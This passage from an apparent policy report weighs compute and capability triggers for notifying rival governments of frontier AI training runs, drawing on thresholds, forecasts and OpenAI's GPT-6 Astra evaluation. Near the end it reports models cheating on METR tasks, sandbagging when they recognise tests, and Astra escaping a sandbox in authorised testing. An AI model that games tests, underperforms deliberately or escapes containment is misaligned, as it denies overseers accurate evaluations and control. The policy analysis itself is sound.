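With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, only the EU method would make this model notifiable. (The EU's actual threshold is lower, so the model would exceed it on any of these counts.)

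### GPT-5 and the growth of post-training

Until recently these choices made little difference. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so a definition that left out post-training would have undercounted total compute by about 1%.

Around September 2024, researchers developed ways to use much more compute effectively in reinforcement learning, which led to "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining tenfold and keep the same performance. As an example, Epoch supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the newer methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could match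 its performance.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, but was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Had OpenAI kept to its earlier pattern of growth, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch thinks competition left OpenAI too little time to run the experiments and collect the data needed to post-train a larger model. These are outside estimates, and Epoch calls the exact numbers uncertain.

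A rule that required notice of each run larger than the last would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5, the more capable model. A fixed threshold set between the sizes of the two runs would have done the same. Counting experiments might have reversed the order, since Epoch believes that GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5. Epoch bases this on projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Such a total would better measure a company's effort, but it isn't tied to any one event.

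Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. It cited an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, and thought this pace could not last much more than a year before post-training took up most of the budget. Once post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, counting only pre-training misses half the total. The definition therefore has to include post-training even if larger runs return.

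### When the notice falls due

A notice could be due when the company plans the run, when the run starts, when the count crosses the threshold or when the run ends. The end is the easiest to justify technically, because the company then has a final figure. But a notice at the end gives other governments no warning, and it is often unclear whether the run ends with pretraining or post-training. The company can identify the crossing exactly if it keeps good logs, but nothing changes at the data centre at that moment, and with a cumulative count the crossing may come during post-training or after release.

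The start of pretraining is a better date. The European Commission describes the large pretraining run as the foundational training on a large amount of data that builds a model's general capabilities, and distinguishes it from the smaller experiments that often come first. Developers know when they launch this run, but a trigger tied only to the start would miss a run that a developer expected to be small and later extended.

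The duty to notify under Article 52 of the AI Act depends partly on what the developer knows. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the compute condition or it becomes known that it will. The guidelines tell developers to estimate their compute before pretraining begins, since they have to reserve chips by then. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its actual and expected compute, and notify the Commission if the total later turns out to be above the threshold.

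This often gives early notice but does not guarantee it. Suppose a company plans to start a run on 1 June. If it finishes its estimate on 1 March, the notice is due by 15 March, eleven weeks before the run. If it finishes on 31 May, the notice is not due until 14 June, almost two weeks into the run. A home government would then need more time to pass the notice on. To guarantee a fixed lead time, an agreement has to count the deadline back from the start of the run, as the Stockholm Document did with its 42 days.

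Under the BIS rule in the Federal Register, companies would instead have reported on fixed dates (15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January), each time covering the activities they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions about topics such as security and test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. After reporting once, a company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. These confirmations are worth copying, because without them the recipient cannot tell whether a silent company has no large run or has failed to report one. BIS expected the rule to apply to 15 companies at most.

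Under a quarterly schedule, a training run can end before its first report is due. If a company decided on 16 April to start a run on 1 May, its first report would be due on 15 July. With 50,000 of the chips in the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 58 days and would be over by the end of June. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warned in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that quarterly reports might also miss rapid breakthroughs, and recommended that BIS be able to ask for reports outside the schedule. Scheduled reports combine easily with notice of individual events, as they did in the Stockholm Document. AI companies could report their plans each quarter and then confirm each run before it starts.

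Belfield would require companies to notify their home government before a frontier training run, and would expand the requirements over time. At first, companies would only announce planned runs. Later, they would submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, which is the structured argument for acceptable safety that regulators require of nuclear power plants. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve each run, as with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

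Each step would give the home government more to pass on. Approval has a date and a document, so officials would not have to judge when a plan had become firm. But approval would also associate the government with the run, and a rival might read it as state sponsorship. The workload looks manageable, at between five and 20 notices a year. That range follows from Belfield's expectation that international governance will concentrate on five to ten companies, and his statement that companies capable of frontier runs do only one or two a year. His proposals assume that progress will continue to depend on very large concentrations of chips. He accepts that better algorithms or advances in training across many sites would weaken the case for his proposals.

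### Runs that are divided or relabelled

Russia could keep military exercises below the Vienna Document's limits by treating them as separate, and training runs are easier to divide than exercises. A company can stop a run before it reaches the notification threshold, save the weights, and resume training from them under another project name. It can also train several models and merge their weights, or give part of the work to a subsidiary or contractor.

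Training runs are sometimes interrupted or split up for ordinary reasons. Developers restart runs after hardware faults, and some runs need more than one cluster. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explaining that the company trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one was large enough. A definition that required a run to have one site or one uninterrupted period would therefore exclude some of the largest runs even if nobody tried to evade it.

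A training run is best defined by the model it produces. The European Commission already counts the compute behind any weights that a developer merges into a model or uses as its starting point, along with compute that others use on the developer's behalf. If a company pauses a run and renames it, the earlier compute stays in the total because the new weights descend from the old ones. Under a similar test, the compute for a large run that a company calls "research" also counts if the weights or private data from that run go into the model.

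A trigger for use between governments could then read as follows:

> A developer must give notice before it begins or resumes training if it expects the compute used to produce the resulting weights to exceed the threshold. This includes compute used to train earlier weights, run reinforcement learning and generate private synthetic data, across all sites, affiliates and contractors. If the developer only later finds that it will exceed the threshold, it must give notice within a fixed number of days. A single run above the threshold requires notice even if the developer discards the result.

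The drawback is that the evidence for such a count is almost all in the company's own records. The California Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and consider whether a developer can know before training that it is covered, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. One large pretraining run does well on all three criteria. A total that includes synthetic data and several rounds of reinforcement learning is harder to predict and much harder to verify from abroad. Governments could limit the problem by asking for separate figures for the largest single run and the cumulative total, so that at least the first can be compared with estimates based on satellite images and power use.

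## Setting and revising a compute threshold

Governments that agree on what counts towards training compute still have to choose a threshold. Lawmakers in several countries have already set one for their own companies.

### The levels in law

| Instrument | Level (FLOP) | Status in late 2026 | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Presumption of systemic risk; notice to the Commission within two weeks; model tests, risk reduction, cybersecurity, incident reports |
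| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | Public safety information; incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect January 2027 | Much the same as in California |
| South Korea, decree under the AI Framework Act | About 10²⁶, combined with capability and social impact | In force | Classification as a high-performance system |
| China, TC260 framework | Near 10²⁶ | Guidance | A separate tier for advanced systems |
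| US, Great American AI Act | Comparable | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Would define the most powerful systems under the act |
| US, Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Revoked January 2025 | Notice of planned training; reports on security and safety tests |
| US, AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | 10²⁶ | Withdrawn 2025 | Requirements on "controlled models" |

The levels for South Korea, China and the congressional draft come from *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (GCSP, 2026), which gives only approximate figures. It is an opinion article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes. (TC260 is the Chinese committee that writes cybersecurity standards.) Illinois may join the list, since *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) named it among the states considering transparency bills for frontier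 developers.

Chinese and American reference points are therefore close, but the American thresholds now in law come from states, and no federal threshold is in force. The Chinese threshold sorts systems into tiers and does not by itself require anyone to report. Both sides would also have to count the same operations for a shared figure to mean much, because including compute for post-training and synthetic data can nearly double a model's total. Still, a negotiator could propose 10²⁶ without asking either government to adopt the other's number.

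### Missed events and surplus notices

A compute threshold can be set above, at or below the frontier. When *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) compared the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with the European one of 10²⁵, probably no existing model had reached the first, and only a handful had passed the second. The American order therefore focused on future models, whose abilities are the hardest to predict, and risked missing dangerous models that already existed. A lower threshold leaves a margin of safety but also covers models that turn out to be harmless.

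If governments agree on a compute threshold that is too high, large training runs will go unannounced, but if it is too low, companies will have to disclose their plans for little benefit.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would exceed each level. They expected the computing power available for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They divided this share between large and small models in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median totals, with 90% intervals in brackets. The yearly figures are differences between successive medians, except in the last row, where the forecast itself is yearly.

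| Level (FLOP) | Total by end of 2026 | New in 2026 | New in 2027 | New in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 77 (51–119) | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| 10²⁶ | 24 (12–38) | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| 10²⁷ | 2 (0–5) | 2 | 8 | 17 |
| At least a tenth of the largest model | – | 15 | 16 | 15 |

If each model led to one notice, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have produced a notice about every eleven days in 2026, and a threshold of 10²⁶ one every three weeks. Kumar and Manning warn that growth on this scale could strain regulators, who have to supervise every model above the threshold. Reading a notice takes much less work than supervising a model, so a government office could probably handle either level. The stronger objection to 10²⁵ is that most of the notices would concern models well behind the frontier, which a rival has little reason to worry about.

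The forecast's count of models only approximates the number of notices. It leaves out failed runs and models that are never released, both of which could require a notice. It also includes models from countries that may not join an agreement.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts a similar total for 10²⁶, about 30 models by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. But Epoch expects 80 models by the start of 2028, while Kumar and Manning expect 47. Their agreement on 2026 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both extrapolate from the same Epoch database. When Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, every observed count fell within their 90% intervals, but they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

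Later data support the forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP better than the one for 10²⁶. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵, up from 24 at the end of 2024 and roughly on course for the 45 that Kumar and Manning expected by the end of 2025. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶). xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶, brought the number above 10²⁶ to three. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2025 was seven, and the bottom of their range was three. Informal estimates put one or two 2026 models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, but these are guesses based on likely chip numbers and running times.

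Both forecasts also predate GPT-5 and the shift towards post-training. Transformer describes reports from late 2024 that companies were no longer getting enough from scaling up pretraining. Forecasts based on the older pattern of growth may therefore be less reliable.

Of the 33 models on Epoch's list, 26 came from American companies, four from Chinese ones, two from Mistral in France and one from Saudi Aramco. At a threshold of 10²⁶, the United States would have sent every notice. At a lower threshold, China would have sent some, but American notices would still have outnumbered Chinese ones by more than six to one. American negotiators could reasonably object to either threshold, since a country with fewer chips could keep its best models out of the exchange.

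### How a fixed threshold drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that now needs C₀ FLOP will need

C = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

after t years. With a threefold yearly gain, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP needs 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, two years later. A company could then build an equivalent of today's notifiable model with a run about a ninth of the size of the threshold, and no notice would be due.

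| Yearly efficiency gain | FLOP needed after two years | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |

According to Epoch AI, existing estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.8 to 5.3 times, and the pace is not well known. Ball puts it at around 400% a year, which is a fivefold gain if he means an increase of 400%. President Biden signed the American order in October 2023. Three years later, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP then would need 1.7 × 10²⁵ at the low rate and 6.7 × 10²³ at the high one. The threshold needed to cover the same capability today therefore differs 25-fold between the two rates.

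Efficiency doesn't improve smoothly either. Epoch credits reasoning techniques with a tenfold cut in pretraining compute, which equals about two years of progress at the rate of threefold per year.

The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold falls further behind the frontier over time. According to an early count by Epoch AI, only two models had used more than 10²³ FLOP in 2020, but developers released over 40 models of that size in 2023. In the same analysis, Epoch expected the top models to pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 if compute continued to grow fourfold a year. The first model above 10²⁶ in Epoch's data, Grok-3, was released in February 2025.

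Because of these two trends, regulators have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same capability, but raise it to keep the number of notices steady. Heim and Koessler recognise this dilemma, and add that the right direction also depends on how well society can defend itself against the models and on how many people want to misuse them.

Notices between governments are meant to prevent alarm, so the test is whether a run is unusually large for its time. This is a reason to raise the threshold as frontier runs get larger. The spread of a dangerous ability to smaller models is a separate problem, and a training threshold low enough to address it would also cover hundreds of ordinary runs.

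### Whether compute is the right measure

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and researchers have measured this relationship, described by scaling laws, over a wide range of sizes. A company can estimate compute cheaply before training starts, and cutting it to avoid a rule generally produces a weaker model. A cloud provider can confirm the amount without learning the company's methods. Because compute costs money, a threshold also tends to spare small developers. Test results and user numbers are better indicators of risk, but they aren't available before the model exists. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise says that laws use thresholds mainly because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, if imperfectly.

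The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker questioned in a 2024 paper whether training compute is a good proxy for risk, and warned that thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper pointed to real difficulties but lacked nuance about what a threshold is for. They argued that passing a threshold should lead to a closer look at the model, and that the results should determine which safeguards it needs.

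Hooker warned that compute thresholds would become obsolete, and this has proved largely correct for fixed thresholds. The EU threshold covered a handful of models in mid-2024 and more than 30 a year later, many of which were no longer at the frontier.

Later evidence has also made one of Heim and Koessler's recommendations outdated. They wanted regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and, in the largest ordinary case they knew of, about 14%. They also thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. Large-scale reinforcement learning has since made the first assumption unsafe. GPT-5 weakens the second but does not refute it, because GPT-5 was not several generations ahead of GPT-4.5. According to Ball, many thresholds that lawmakers designed before reasoning models appeared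 would have missed those models, even though they were plainly at the frontier.

It is still unclear whether compute is a good enough guide to danger. When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI estimates its compute from its scores on standard tests. For models whose compute is known, these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is close enough to show that compute and performance are related. But Epoch compares only models of roughly similar efficiency, and it does not apply the method to reasoning models because the relationship may be different for them.

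A compute threshold can also miss frontier models. Bommasani and colleagues gave eight examples of frontier models as of March 2025. Four of them are absent from Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP: Meta's Llama 3.3, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Turbo S. Epoch could not confidently rule out another 22 models, so some of the four may belong on the list. But a threshold of 10²⁶ would almost certainly have missed all four, including the three Chinese models, which the US government would most have wanted to know about.

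A compute threshold can also miss specialised models. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools for biology, such as programs that predict the shape of proteins, generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. The 2023 order had a separate threshold for biological models. Heim and Koessler were unsure that such thresholds make sense, because the link between compute and capability is poorly established in biology and many laboratories could exceed a low limit.

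Outsiders can verify compute only if they have access. Epoch could not give a figure for eight of the 33 models it covered. It estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the American threshold, but if that estimate is too low by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is 1.4 × 10²⁶, which is above it. A foreign government relying on public evidence could not have told whether OpenAI was required to give notice.

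### Ways to revise the threshold

Domestic regulators can usually change a compute threshold without a new law. The European Commission may amend the EU threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware, and the 2023 US executive order required the Commerce Secretary to update its technical conditions regularly. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers also provide for replacing the metric itself.

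Changing a threshold set by two governments requires both to consent, and either may prefer the old number. The Vienna Document kept the same troop threshold from 1992 to 2011. The largest training runs are growing fivefold a year, so after two years they would use 25 times as much compute as a threshold initially set at the frontier. An agreement could avoid this by including a formula that adjusts the threshold each year unless both governments decide to keep it unchanged.

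**A threshold relative to the largest run.** Kumar and Manning suggest setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model that exists at the start of a period of, say, three months. It would cover any model trained in that period with at least that much compute. Their median forecasts are that 14 to 16 models a year would be covered from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. Past counts varied more than the medians, with 7 models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

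The rule depends on knowing the size of the largest training run. A developer may keep that figure secret, and a government that reports it reveals how far ahead its companies are. One exceptionally large run would also raise the threshold too far. For example, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would exempt every model below 10²⁷. A ranking would be less sensitive to a single large run. Epoch AI, for example, defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released. But a company cannot know before training how many competitors will overtake it by the time of release, so a ranking cannot support advance notice.

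The two governments could publish a new threshold each quarter, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run that either has reported or for which both accept a public estimate. The threshold would never fall below 10²⁶ operations. If the informal estimates of 10²⁷ for the largest models of 2026 are right, the threshold would start at 10²⁶, a level that California's developers already have to track.

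SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered new models only if they both exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A fixed cost threshold automatically allows more compute each year as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the computing speed available per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, so $100 million would buy about 3.7 times as much compute after five years. But spending on the largest runs has been growing about threefold a year, so a fixed cost threshold would still fall behind the frontier, though more slowly than a fixed compute threshold would. Chip and electricity prices also differ between the United States and China, and subsidies make costs hard to compare.

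A revenue test, by contrast, can miss very large training runs, because a state laboratory or a well-funded start-up can carry one out with almost no revenue. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This protects small firms from paperwork, but a foreign government is concerned with the run itself.

**Adjusting for efficiency.** Drafters could use "effective compute", which multiplies the operations in a run by the gains in efficiency since a base year. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. If two governments chose opposite ends of the published range for efficiency gains, their figures for the same run would differ almost ninefold two years after the base year.

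**A capability test after the compute filter.** Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP may show that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, considering factors such as its training data and number of users.

The Strategic Foresight Group, whose proposal GCSP describes, suggests pairing an international reference band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP with demonstrated capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. If a model had to meet both conditions, developers could not know that a notice was due until they had trained and tested it, so the notice would give no advance warning of the training run. Compute alone must therefore be enough to require a notice of a training run. A capability test can be a separate trigger, which would also cover models such as R1 that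 become highly capable on much less compute.

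## Capability findings as a trigger

A model may be able to break into well-protected computers for weeks before a tester sets it a task that reveals it. It may also gain that ability long after training, when someone connects it to better tools. The only event with a date is someone's judgment, based on the evidence, that the model has reached a certain level of capability. A capability trigger therefore has to specify the level, who makes the judgment and how certain they must be.

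### How developers define the levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

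In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

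To judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it has set in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study by human experts. OpenAI calls this a holistic judgment based on all the available evidence.

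The panel's conclusion is a better trigger than the test scores because it comes with a date and a written record. The scores alone would produce too many notices. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU law, explains that some tests can show that a model has not reached a capability level but cannot prove that it has.

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Google DeepMind (2025) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures.

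| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts develop novel ones, or completes the whole process itself | CB-1: known weapons. CB-2: novel weapons | Gives enough help to add severe expected harm |
| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Critical: exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems | No formal threshold in the May 2025 policy | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
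| AI research | High: like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: fully automated research | Doubles the overall pace of AI progress | Accelerates or automates AI research |

The companies do not agree on which dangers to cover. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. Five months later, Google added a level for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's two documents also differ. The one it wrote for regulators includes manipulation as an area still under study. It also covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which is far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm.

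Companies can also change their definitions at any time. Anthropic's change log (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from 2026. The latest revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after one of its models had come close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. If an agreement referred only to "the developer's highest threshold", a company could remove a notifiable event by revising its own policy.

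Governments could instead write a short list of capability levels into the agreement, as the International Health Regulations do with diseases. OpenAI's definition of Critical would be a reasonable starting point for cybersecurity. Its High level is harder to use. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls that threshold vague and points out that a model might massively help human attackers before it automates anything.

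### Commitments to tell the home government

A few company policies already include something like the first half of an international notice. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to notify a relevant US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, the company's standard safeguards at the time. Because the commitment depended on the safeguards a model needed, it could apply before anyone was sure what the model could do. That same month, Anthropic activated the next level of safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

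Under its narrower framework, Google aims to share information with government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A company that believes its safeguards work would have nothing to report under that wording, however capable the model is.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to publishing information about test results for major deployments. According to its document for regulators, OpenAI reports to the authorities in response to an incident, a legal duty or a voluntary commitment. A home government that relied on these policies would receive notices under three different conditions, so it would need its own reporting rule before it could promise notices to another state.

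Some company reports already cross borders. OpenAI wrote its document for regulators partly to meet the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories send model reports and reports of serious incidents to the European Commission. But the Commission receives them as a regulator of models sold in Europe, so this arrangement does not notify a rival government outside the EU.

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was working on a process for reviewing models before release. The draft that companies saw in August left important terms undefined, including what counts as a state-of-the-art model and how much national risk is enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

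### The GPT-6 Astra timeline

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August 2026. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and promised to test the model with government agencies. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release.

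OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company spent the next three and a half weeks gathering evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training. So OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox to run commands on the computer, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary account to full control.

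On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The company still would not say when it would make the model broadly available, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The rollout began two days later, on the date of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Suppose that a company had 24 hours to tell its government about a finding, and the government had another 24 hours to send a notice. The date of the notice would depend on the wording of the trigger:

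| Wording | Duty begins | Notice due by | Time before rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer cannot rule out that the model has reached the level | Night of 6 August | 8 August | 26 days |
| The developer has determined that the model has reached the level | 1 September | 3 September | None |
| 14 days before release of a model at the level | Once the release date is known | 20 August | 14 days, if the date was known in time |

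A "cannot rule out" trigger gives by far the most warning. In this case, even the early notice would have reached Beijing after OpenAI's public statement, so it would mainly have added official confirmation and a contact for questions. But OpenAI chose to publish within a day, and another company might keep such a finding to itself for months.

If the duty to notify begins only when the company is certain, the company controls when it must notify. Under that rule, OpenAI could have continued its tests through September without having to notify anyone. The Health Regulations have the same weakness, since a state's 24 hours to notify start only after it has assessed an outbreak.

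A requirement to give notice before release depends on a release date that may change or never come. OpenAI made its determination on 1 September, less than two weeks before the rollout, so it would have had to send a 14-day notice while it was still investigating. It later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own safeguards. A trigger tied to release would miss a dangerous model that stays in research or internal deployment.

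The drawback of a "cannot rule out" trigger is that it covers more and more models over time. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Once the tests are too easy to rule anything out, developers would have to file a notice for every new frontier model.

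Limiting the duty to the first model from each developer at each level would prevent this. OpenAI has six levels, two in each of three areas, so ten companies with similar lists would produce at most 60 notices, spread over years. OpenAI's announcements suggest a modest pace. It reported in June 2025 that its models were approaching High in biology, first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and reached Critical in September.

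A company can also avoid a finding by not testing. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its routine evaluations from three months to six in 2024, partly to avoid rushed work, and OpenAI's document for regulators provides for a decision every six months on whether to update its report on its most capable models. An agreement would therefore need to set a minimum testing schedule. The trigger could read:

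A developer must tell its home government within 24 hours of first concluding that one of its models has reached a listed capability level, or that it cannot rule this out. The government must pass the notice on within another 24 hours. The developer must test for the listed levels before internal deployment, before release and at least every six months. It must also report any later decision that confirms or withdraws the conclusion.

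### A jump above the previous record

Governments could avoid arguing about capability levels by announcing any model that is much better than its predecessors. The Strategic Foresight Group's capability test is a step toward this, but it needs a numerical measure. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score for each model.

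Suppose a notice is due when a model beats the previous record by at least 2 points. Epoch's record was 125.8 for GPT-4 in 2023, 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That 41.2-point rise could have triggered at most 20 notices between the start of 2024 and Astra's release, or about one every seven weeks. If records had typically risen by 3 points at a time, there would have been 13.

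The rule could also have produced far fewer notices. A series of ten models that each beat the last by 1.9 points would raise the record by 19 points without requiring a notice. Drafters can prevent this by measuring the 2 points from the score of the last model that required a notice. That wording would have required at least three notices since the start of 2024, because each of the three rises between the models above was much larger than 2 points.

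Epoch's scores also change after publication. Re-estimation can move a score by up to a point. For example, o1 scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. If the old record falls by a point and the new one rises by a point, the gap between them grows by 2 points, which equals the threshold. A government could then find that it had failed to announce an event that did not qualify at the time.

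Timing is a bigger problem because Epoch usually scores a model after its release, when other governments already know about it. An index score could help officials check afterwards whether they had missed a significant model, but it cannot support advance notice unless the developer calculates it privately.

OpenAI has proposed a measure that developers could calculate earlier. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, the company calls for shared safety standards. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it suggests using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set common benchmarks. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

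perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where n is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower figure.

A developer can calculate perplexity with little compute during pretraining, months before release. For a fair comparison, every developer would have to use the same text, keep it out of its training data and correct for different ways of splitting text into tokens. Perplexity is also a poor measure of what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at coding or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A trigger based on perplexity alone could therefore miss a model like GPT-5, as a trigger based on pretraining compute would have.

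### How far test results can be trusted

The choice of scoring rule can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For one model, METR obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months.

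None of the three figures is simply correct. A model that cheats on a test has not shown that it can do the task as intended, but finding a way around the rules may be the skill that worries a cybersecurity official. The parties to an agreement would have to decide how to count cheating before they know the result, because afterwards each side would have a reason to prefer one figure.

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that presents the tasks and manages the model's memory. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features designed by OpenAI. If a notice were due at 90%, only the result with the second harness would have required one.

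The higher result usually matters more for notification, since a rival would care about what a capable user could get out of the model. OpenAI's framework applies this principle by testing versions of its models that rarely refuse dangerous requests, with the best tools available. Even then, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of tests as a lower bound. Its published figures for Astra on the newer version of ExploitBench also reflect a special access programme for security work, not the settings that ordinary customers get. A notice should state which settings the developer tested.

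Some models can recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. OpenAI calls it sandbagging when a model's test results differ significantly from its performance in real conditions. OpenAI plans to respond by finding a test method that overcomes the problem or by assuming a cautious upper estimate of the model's capability. An upper estimate makes it harder to rule out a capability level, which is another reason to expect more notices under that wording.

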